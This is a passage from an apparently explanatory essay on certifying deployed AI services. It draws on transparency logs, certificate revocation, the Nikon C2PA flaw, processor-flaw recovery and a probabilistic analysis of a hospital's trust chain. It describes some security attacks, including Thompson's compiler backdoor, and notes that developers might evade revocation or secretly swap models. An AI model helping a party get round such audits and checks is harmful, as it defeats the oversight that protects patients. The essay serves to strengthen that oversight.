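A dishonest log operator could show the hospital a tree that contains a false certificate and show A one without it. Each tree would have valid proofs, so neither party could detect the deception alone. Laurie and colleagues admit that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone solves this problem. The hospital and A could compare signed tree heads, and two heads with the same number of entries but different root hashes would prove that the operator had signed conflicting trees.

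Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness signs a new tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the last one the witness signed. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises* describes a certificate authority, still in preproduction, that logs each certificate before releasing it and has witnesses sign the log. Each certificate comes with the log's proof, the witnesses' signatures and a fresh hardware attestation of the software that signed it.

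Requiring more witness signatures makes it harder for the log to maintain two histories. If the hospital and A each require signatures from three of the same five witnesses, any two groups of three share at least one member, so the log needs the help of only one dishonest witness. If they each require four, the log needs at least three dishonest witnesses.

Web engineers are also planning to make logging part of issuing a certificate. At present, a browser usually accepts a log's signed promise to publish an entry. With Merkle Tree Certificates, the authority puts a batch of certificates in its own tree, signs the tree head once and gives each certificate its inclusion proof. Unmitigated Risk explains that the design was meant to save space, because quantum-resistant signatures are too large to repeat as often as the web does now. An AI scheme has no old software to accommodate, so it could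 require an inclusion proof from the start.

### Why web revocation failed

Once someone finds a false certificate, its issuer can revoke it, but browsers have never had a good way to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The older method is a certificate revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Helme, in *crlite finally a fix for broken revocation*, estimated that a browser would need 2 to 3 gigabytes to store every issuer's list. The alternative was the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser ask the issuer about one certificate at a time. Adam Langley reported on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), that successful checks took a median of about 0.3 seconds and a mean of nearly a second. A page that loads material from many domains may need dozens of checks.

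Most browsers went ahead if a revocation check got no answer, because otherwise a fault at one certificate authority could have blocked all its customers' sites. Langley compared this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept a connection to a bank can usually block the check too.

OCSP also revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025, and Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives this privacy problem as the main reason. At its peak the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. A website can avoid the problem by fetching the OCSP response itself and passing it to visitors, which is called stapling (Let's Encrypt, *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*). But someone who has stolen the site's key can leave the response out, and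 a browser that doesn't require one will accept the certificate.

Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation information only as lists of revoked certificates. Browser makers collect such lists and send their users the most dangerous entries or, in Firefox's case, a heavily compressed version of nearly all the entries. This works much better than OCSP did, but it doesn't help the many other programs that never check whether a certificate has been revoked.

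### Why certificates now expire sooner

A browser can check a certificate's expiry date against its own clock, without a revocation list or a response from the certificate authority. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that status services fail partly because several parties must act, and that authorities often miss the deadline for revoking certificates, which is 24 hours in some cases. Twenty-five authorities and all four browser makers voted for shorter certificate lifetimes. Five authorities abstained, and none voted against.

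The CA/Browser Forum's first rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. The limit was later 39 months, which the forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) reduced to 825 days. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* lists the dates of the current steps. The last column below shows how long, on average, a thief who stole a key at a random moment could use its certificate if revocation didn't work at all.

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Average time left to the thief |
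|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The forum is also reducing how long an authority may reuse its proof that an applicant controls a domain, from 398 days to 10, because a new certificate based on an old check is not much better than an old certificate.

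Some certificate authorities are moving faster. Let's Encrypt will reduce its standard certificate lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in 2028, and it already offers certificates that last six days, according to Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026).

Short lifetimes also cause failures when someone forgets to renew a certificate. In a DigiCert survey reported in Help Net Security's *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (2026), 34% of companies had suffered an outage from an expired certificate, and nearly a quarter said their worst certificate incident had cost more than $250,000. In a CyberArk survey cited in TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes*, 72% of respondents had had a certificate-related outage in the previous year. Both companies sell tools for managing certificates, and the gap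 between their figures suggests that neither is precise. The risk is still real, so an AI scheme with short-lived certificates would have to automate renewal.

### Nikon's cameras

The camera maker Nikon had to revoke a whole set of certificates in September 2025, and an AI scheme could face a similar situation. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a camera sign its photographs so that viewers can distinguish them from altered or AI-generated images. On August 27, Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to the Z6III, its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service.

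Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to misuse the Nikon Z6 III's C2PA signing. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera could combine several exposures into one picture and would sign the result even if one of them came from a camera without C2PA. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He never extracted the camera's key but, like the intruder at DigiNotar, got the device to sign something it should not have signed.

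Nikon suspended the service on September 5 and later that month invalidated every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers also lost the credentials on their pictures. Nikon had little choice, because the flaw had existed since the launch and the signatures on real and manipulated pictures were equally valid.

*Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (PetaPixel, 2025) describes two gaps in the revocation. Cameras deleted their certificates only when they next connected to Nikon's cloud, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing pictures. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. With that setting on, Horshack's pictures failed the check, as they should. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic, which Nikon could not do itself.

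An AI developer could exploit both gaps by keeping its server from receiving news of a revocation and by supplying customers with software that doesn't check. The hospital's own software should therefore fetch the certificate's status from the auditor or a log. If it can't get a recent answer, it should reject the certificate rather than ignore the missing answer, as the browsers mistakenly did.

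### Recovery after a flaw in a processor

When researchers find a flaw in a secure processor, revoking every chip would shut down machines whose owners have already installed the fix. Verifiers need a way to tell patched machines from unpatched ones, even though an unpatched machine may be able to report a false version.

Intel faced this problem in August 2018, after researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that could read SGX attestation keys without opening the machine. Intel calls its procedure trusted computing base recovery, after the hardware and firmware that the protection depends on. In its current form, it works roughly as follows:

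1. Intel releases new firmware with a higher security version number.
2. The patched processor derives a new key from its built-in secret and the new version number, as AMD's chips do. A thief who has only the old key can't derive the new one.
3. Intel certifies the new key and publishes a signed list that marks older versions as out of date.
4. Verifiers download the list and reject reports from machines that have not been updated.
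5. The owner of each service replaces any passwords and keys that the machine held before the patch, since an attacker may already have copied them.

A patch may not fully secure a machine. After Foreshadow, some patched machines were still vulnerable if they ran two tasks at once on the same processor core, so Intel's checking service reported that they needed a configuration change.

Intel offers an early version of its list when a flaw becomes public and a standard version some weeks later, which gives operators time to install the patch. A hospital that uses the standard version will accept vulnerable machines during those weeks. An operator that delivers the list to the hospital could also keep sending an old one until it expires, so the hospital should get the list directly from Intel.

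Recovery doesn't show which older signatures are genuine. If auditor A ran its tests in an enclave on a machine that was vulnerable at the time, someone may have forged the result, and A should repeat the tests. If A tested the model in some other way, the audit is still valid and only the server needs attention. A public log can help, because a signature logged before anyone could have known of the flaw is more credible than one that first appears afterwards. Recovery fails if the attacker has the built-in secret, or if the makers offer no fix, as with TEE.fail.

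### Which changes end an AI certificate

It will still be true in December that the model with hash H obtained result R in March, but the result may no longer be a good guide to the service the hospital uses. The scheme should therefore issue two certificates: a permanent record of the test, and a temporary approval confirming that the result still applies to a particular service. Only the approval needs an expiry date, but A can revoke the record if it proves false.

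The approval should list the changes that end it. Hashes detect some of these changes, but people have to report the others.

| Change | Does a hash detect it? | Suggested effect on the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Ends at once, unless A has approved the new version, such as a quantized copy |
| System prompt | Yes, if the measured configuration includes it | Ends, but A can renew it after automated tests |
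| Tools | A new tool, yes; a change in what an outside tool does, no | Ends if the tool gives the model powers that A did not test |
| Filters | Yes, if they run on the measured machine; no, if they are an outside service | Ends if anyone removes or weakens a filter |
| Ownership | No | The developer must report it within days, and A reviews its findings about the company |
| Serious incident | No | A suspends the approval until it has investigated |

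Changes to the system prompt, tools and filters are the usual forms of configuration drift. A change of ownership is harder to notice, because a new owner could dismiss the safety team without changing any hash. The law or A's contract should therefore require the developer to report such changes and penalize concealing them.

An approval can also become outdated even when the service hasn't changed. If someone publishes a new way to make models ignore their safeguards, A's earlier test results may no longer be reliable. A should repeat the affected tests for all the models it has approved.

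Under a strict rule about filters, a developer that finds a dangerous gap might leave it open until A can approve the fix. The scheme could allow emergency changes that only add restrictions, with provisional approval for seven days. A would still have to test these changes, because they can do harm, for example by blocking legitimate questions about overdoses. A should also revoke its approval of the faulty version, or the developer could later return to it with a valid certificate.

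#### Who may revoke

Auditor A should be able to revoke what it has signed, but it may hesitate because revoking can mean admitting a mistake. The supervisor therefore also needs the power to revoke what A has signed, especially if it has found that A did not audit thoroughly. The developer should be able to withdraw approval of its own service, since it will often be the first to learn of a stolen key or a wrong setting, but it should not be able to restore that approval alone. Hospitals and researchers could report problems and receive an answer by a fixed deadline.

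Whoever can revoke a certificate can shut down services that people depend on, and a government might use that power against a foreign company. One way to limit the power would be to let either A or the supervisor suspend an approval for 72 hours, but require both to sign a longer suspension or a permanent withdrawal. If A refused, an appeal body could provide the second signature. Every decision should go into the public log with a reason. Where the full reason would help attackers, the log could give a general category and a hash of the details, and the supervisor would publish the details later.

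#### What happens to the hospital

The hospital may have hundreds of staff using the service when the approval ends. If its software disconnects, the interruption could harm patients, but if it only displays a warning, staff will probably ignore it and the revocation will achieve little.

The right response depends on the reason and on the task. After a change of ownership, the hospital could continue using the service for some weeks but not introduce it in new departments. If A finds a fault in a tool, the hospital could switch off that tool and keep the rest. If someone may have replaced the model, the hospital should stop sending patient records immediately. For important tasks, the hospital needs a substitute it has already tested, such as an earlier approved version, another supplier or a paper procedure. The certificate's status should therefore be more specific than "valid" or "revoked",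 and the hospital should decide in advance how its software will respond to each status.

### Expiry and the cost of repeated audits

Web authorities can shorten certificate lifetimes because a computer can confirm control of a domain in seconds. Even an AAL-1 audit takes weeks, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that it costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A full audit for each 47-day certificate would be very expensive and perhaps impossible to finish in time.

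The auditor can avoid this by auditing once a year and renewing the approval every week. Before each renewal, A's software would confirm that the hashes are unchanged or approved, that automated tests are within their limits, and that no serious incident is unresolved. The table compares three arrangements, using invented prices of $450,000 per audit and $500 per renewal.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Longest time that the hospital could rely on an approval after A finds a serious fault, if revocation fails |
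|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit, one-year approval | $450,000 | 1 year |
| Audit every 47 days, 47-day approval | $3.5 million | 47 days |
| Yearly audit, 7-day approval | $476,000 | 7 days |

Weekly renewal also lets A stop a service it no longer trusts by not renewing its approval, whereas a one-year approval would stay valid until A acted or the year ended. But an attack on A's renewal system could stop every service that A has approved. Let's Encrypt advises its users to renew after about two-thirds of a certificate's lifetime, which for a seven-day approval would leave a little over two days to repair a fault. If the repair takes longer, a backup auditor with its own key could issue short extensions.

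Weekly renewals make the hospital react sooner to a known fault, but they don't help A discover one that only a full audit would find. Let *C* be the cost of a full audit and *T* the time between audits in years. Let *n* be the number of such faults that arise each year, and *D* the yearly harm from each while nobody knows about it. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 on average, if every audit finds it, so the total yearly cost is

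*C*/*T* + *n* × *D* × *T*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C* / (*n* × *D*)). With an audit cost of $450,000, one fault every two years and harm of $4 million a year, the best interval is √0.45 ≈ 0.67 years, or about eight months. Four times the harm would halve the best interval.

These inputs are invented, and nobody can estimate *D* well for a rare disaster. But the formula shows why developers shouldn't choose the interval. A developer that bears only a quarter of the harm would do best with an audit every 16 months, twice the interval that is best for everyone. The supervisor should set the maximum interval, and renewals should stop automatically when the last full audit is older than that.

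## A worked judgement of a complete chain

A supplier offers the hospital an AI assistant that answers ward doctors' questions about drug doses. Auditor A has signed a certificate that the assistant is safe for this use. The server attests to the software it is running, and the hospital's computer has verified every signature. The purchasing committee still has to decide how much to trust the certificate, and it can begin by listing what it would have to believe to rely on it.

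| Link | What the hospital must believe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's key | The chip maker certified only keys inside genuine chips, and nobody has stolen its own signing key | 0.99 |
| Untampered machine | Nobody with access to the server has extracted its attestation key or interfered with its memory | 0.95 |
| Sound measured code | The software with the approved hash loads the audited weights and has no back door | 0.97 |
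| Valid test | A's test measures whether the advice is safe on wards like this hospital's | 0.80 |
| Honest and competent auditor | A ran the test properly and reported it truthfully | 0.90 |
| Unchanged configuration | The assistant still has the system prompt, tools and filters that A tested | 0.90 |

These probabilities are illustrative. The test has the lowest probability because A may have used tidy exam questions, whereas doctors type in shorthand about patients with failing kidneys who take six other drugs. The committee also assumes, among other things, that the hash function is secure and that the hospital's own checking software is sound.

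### The chance that every link holds

If the links fail independently, the chance that all six hold is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.59

Each link has at least a 0.80 probability of holding, but there is a 41% chance that at least one is broken. A salesperson who presented only the first three links, which concern hardware and software, could quote a probability of 0.91.

Multiplying gives the wrong answer if the links are not independent, but two limits hold in every case. Picture 100 equally likely situations. The key fails in one of them, the machine in 5, the code in 3, the test in 20, the auditor in 10 and the configuration in 10. If no two failures ever occur in the same situation, they spoil 49 situations and leave 51. Any overlap would spoil fewer, so the chance that all the links hold can't be below 0.51. At the other extreme, every other failure occurs in one of the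 20 situations where the test fails anyway. That leaves 80 intact, and there can't be more, because the test spoils 20 by itself. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that link *i* holds, the general rule is

1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses both multiplication and the more pessimistic calculation behind the lower limit, which it calls the "sum of doubts". (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The paper suggests using the sum of doubts for conservative estimates in small arguments whose parts are all well supported. The lower limit soon becomes useless as arguments get longer. With 30 links at 0.97 each, it is 0.10, while the product is 0.40.

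Where the true figure falls between the limits depends on why links fail. A dishonest developer might bribe the auditor, change the configuration and tamper with the server, so that these failures occur together and the figure is above 0.59. But a developer that already has a friendly auditor does not need to tamper with the server. If dishonest developers break only the link that is easiest for them, the failures tend to occur together less often than they would by chance, and the figure moves towards 0.51.

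*Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, says a network of trust is as secure as its weakest link. For the hospital's chain that would be 0.80, which is the upper limit. *Ten Risks of PKI* (Ellison and Schneier, 2000), an essay on what certificate systems fail to solve, calls a chain "weaker than the weakest link". This is true whenever another link can fail while the weakest one holds.

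### What a broken link means

The figure of 0.59 is the probability that the certificate gives the hospital a sound reason to think the assistant is safe, which is different from the probability that it is safe. If A's test turns out to be poor, the assistant may still give excellent advice, but the hospital would need other evidence of that. *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (Maurer, 1996) builds this distinction into a mathematical model of certificate chains. In the model, a statement is valid for a user if she can derive it from her certificates and what she already trusts. An invalid statement may still be true, but she has no evidence for it.

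Suppose the assistant is safe with probability 0.98 if every link holds and 0.70 if any link is broken. The overall probability that it is safe is then

0.59 × 0.98 + 0.41 × 0.70 ≈ 0.87

The 0.98 allows for rare faults that even a good test can miss. The 0.70 should depend on how the link broke. If A was careless, the hospital knows only what it knew about the assistant before the audit. If the developer secretly swapped the model, it probably had a reason it didn't want to disclose, and the hospital should be more suspicious than if there had been no certificate. Replacing 0.70 with 0.40 reduces the total to about 0.74.

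### Where an improvement helps most

Suppose the supplier offers to spend more on one part of the chain. It could hire an independent company to guard the server, which might raise the machine link from 0.95 to 0.999. Or it could pay for a better test, built from real ward questions and marked by pharmacists, which might raise the test link from 0.80 to 0.95.

| Change | If links are independent | Lower limit | Upper limit |
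|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Machine raised to 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Key, machine and code all perfect | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Test raised to 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Guarding the server makes a machine failure 50 times less likely but adds only three percentage points to the total, while the better test adds eleven by making a test failure only four times less likely. Even perfect hardware and software would add less than the better test, because raising a link from *p* to *p*′ multiplies the total by *p*′/*p*, and a link already at 0.95 has little room to rise.

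A second auditor might help more than either. In Maurer's example, one path of certificates supports a conclusion with probability 0.504, and adding a separate path with probability 0.612 raises the total to 0.81. But if both paths run through one further party before they reach the conclusion, the total falls to 0.54, because both then depend on that party. Similarly, if the hospital's chain had a second auditor as reliable as A and with its own test, the certificate would give sound support if at least one of the two audits were good. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.80 × 0.90)² ≈ 0.92, which raises the whole chain to about 0.76. If the second auditor reuses A's test, the chain reaches only 0.65.

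#### Why these numbers are not estimates

Nobody has records of thousands of certified medical assistants that show how often each link failed. Jøsang (1999), in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, argues that no objective measure of a system's security exists, so any such figure expresses somebody's belief. These beliefs should differ between buyers. If the developer owns the server and the hospital fears fraud, 0.95 is far too high for the machine. Lowering that figure to 0.60 reduces the whole chain to 0.37. Guarding the server would then raise the chain to 0.62, while the better test would raise it only to 0.44, so the ranking of the two improvements reverses.

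The calculation helps find the belief a decision depends on. If the committee can't agree whether to assign the test 0.60 or 0.95, it should re-examine the test before discussing the chips. Maurer points out that the confidence a person needs depends on the purpose, and suggests that 0.3 might be enough for a birthday invitation but not for an important contract. The hospital could accept a weaker chain for an assistant that drafts appointment letters than for one that advises on doses.

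The committee can also do without probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method in which people list every reason for doubt and count how many they have resolved. A committee that had resolved 14 of 20 doubts would write "14 out of 20", but should not read this as 70%. The method's weakness is that a doubt about the font in A's report counts as much as one about A's honesty. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) rejects any single measure of confidence and considers the case in favour, the objections and the remaining doubts separately.

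### What the six links leave out

The committee gave the measured code 0.97 because A had read it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how this could fail even if A read every line. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes an attack on a compiler:

1. The attacker adds code that recognises Unix's login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password of the attacker's choice. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
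2. The attacker adds more code, which recognises the compiler itself and inserts both additions whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs the result as the official compiler and deletes both additions from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiles the clean source gets a compiler with both additions, even though neither appears in any source code. A reproducible build of the assistant's software would not reveal such a back door, though checking it with a second compiler might. Thompson also warned that an attacker could put a similar flaw in a processor's internal instructions, where it would be almost impossible to find. The 2025 flaw in AMD's update check made such an attack more plausible.

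Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not write entirely themselves. A hospital that followed this rule could not use computers at all. His suggestion that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software is more practical. It also means the hospital can't replace all its judgements about people with technical checks.

Ellison and Schneier question what it means to call a certificate issuer "trusted". In cryptography the word means only that the issuer looks after its private key, not that it knows whether the certificate's contents are true. In 2000, the companies that certified websites put domain names and business names in their certificates, though they neither assigned the domain names nor registered the businesses. Similarly, A may be excellent at testing language models without being an authority on doses for patients with kidney failure. The hospital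 should ask whether a clinical pharmacist approved the test, and perhaps require the pharmacist's signature too.

The essay also points out a weakness at the hospital's end. The hospital needs a list of root keys to check a certificate, though it needs no secrets. Someone who can add a key to that list can issue certificates that pass every check. A supplier that installs its own software on the hospital's computers may be able to add one.

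### Why trust need not be transitive

The hospital has never met A, and accepts its signature only because the supervisor S and the accreditation body N vouch for it. Researchers disagree about whether trust passes along a chain in this way. *Transitive Trust* states that if one person trusts a second and the second trusts a third, the first trusts the third, often without knowing it. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue that nobody should have to accept this, because the second person could then add to the first person's risks without permission.

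Christianson (2013) gives an example in *Living in an Impossible World*. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car superbly. But Carol is attracted to Bob and takes special care of his car, so Alice gets worse service. Bob is honest, and he is right about his own car. A famous teaching hospital might recommend the dosing assistant just as honestly, after the supplier had sent its best engineers to set it up there. A small hospital that followed the advice might get only a telephone number to call for help.

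Christianson shows that trust does not always pass on. Even if Alice trusts Bob's judgement and Bob would believe what Carol told him, Alice may be wrong to believe what Carol tells her, because Carol may tell the two of them different things. In his example, Carol gives Alice a string of digits to pass on to Bob as his key, but Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Similarly, A may be right to believe the developer's written answers during an audit, when the developer could lose its certificate for lying, but that gives the hospital no reason to believe the developer's sales staff.

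Christianson also separates trust from reliance, which does pass along a chain. Suppose Bob issues a security certificate and relies on Carol to run the tests for it. Alice then relies on Carol too, even if she has never heard of her. But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill to repeat them, she can check the result and doesn't have to trust Carol. The hospital could likewise depend less on A by having its own pharmacists repeat part of the test. A has to keep its questions secret from the developer, but it could release some after each audit and replace them for the next one.

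In Maurer's model, trust comes in levels and passes on only where the user has allowed it. Level 1 is trust in someone to certify, level 2 is trust in someone to recommend certifiers, and level 3 is trust in someone to recommend people who recommend certifiers. Two rules govern what a user may conclude, and both require the user to already believe that the signer's key is authentic.

- If she trusts the signer at level 1 and the signer has certified another party's key, she may accept that key.
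- If she trusts the signer at level *i* + 1 and the signer has recommended another party at level *i*, she may trust that party at level *i*.

Maurer's rules for keys also fit audits. The hospital needs level 1 trust in A, which it can derive from level 2 trust in S. It can derive its trust in S from level 3 trust in N, but it can't derive its trust in N from anything. N may have accredited blood-testing laboratories well for decades, but choosing a good supervisor of AI auditors takes different knowledge.

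Maurer thinks trust fades very quickly along such a path and that a sensible system would use few levels. He suggests giving trust at level *i* a probability of *a*ⁱ, for some *a* below 1. If *a* is 0.9, level 3 trust in N is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. A hospital that knew A only through N and S could then give the auditor link at most 0.73 instead of 0.90, and the whole chain would fall to 0.48 or less. Maurer's model leaves out revocation and needs exact probabilities, although he proposed working with ranges as future research.

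### Questions to ask before buying

*Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"*, a reply published online, accepted many of Ellison and Schneier's points but criticized the essay for leaving the reader without a resolution. A purchasing committee in particular needs to know which answers are bad enough to end the discussion. The questions below start with the test and the auditor because those are the hospital's weaker links, and it can ask about them without knowing about chips.

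1. **What exactly did the auditor certify?** Stop if the answer is "safety" in general, with no named task, group of patients or measured failure rate.
2. **Why should the test predict what happens on our wards?** Stop if nobody with clinical knowledge approved the test, or if it left out patients whom the hospital treats. An attestation that a filter checked every reply doesn't answer this question.
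3. **Who chose and paid the auditor, and who checks its work?** Stop if the developer did both and nobody ever repeats any of the auditor's tests.
4. **What did the auditor not examine?** Stop if the supplier won't show the list of exclusions, or if the list includes something the hospital will use, such as the assistant's link to a drug database.
5. **Whose word did the auditor accept?** Stop if an important result came from the developer or an unnamed subcontractor and the auditor did not check it.
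6. **How will our software notice a change?** Stop if the certificate covers only the weights and the developer can alter the system prompt, tools or filters without a new approval.
7. **Who supplies the approved measurements for the server's software?** Stop if only the developer does.
8. **Who can open the server?** If the answer is the developer alone, stop if the hospital is relying on attestation to detect fraud. A hospital that is worried only about mistakes can continue.
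9. **Who controls the program that checks the certificates, and its list of roots?** Stop if the supplier does and the hospital can't use another program.
10. **What happens on the ward if someone withdraws the approval tonight?** Stop if staff would see only a warning they could dismiss, or if the hospital has no substitute that it has tried.
11. **Who pays if the certificate was wrong?** Ellison and Schneier found that every certificate issuer whose terms they had read disclaimed all liability. Stop if the developer, the auditor and the supplier all do the same, because the hospital would then carry the whole cost of their mistakes.
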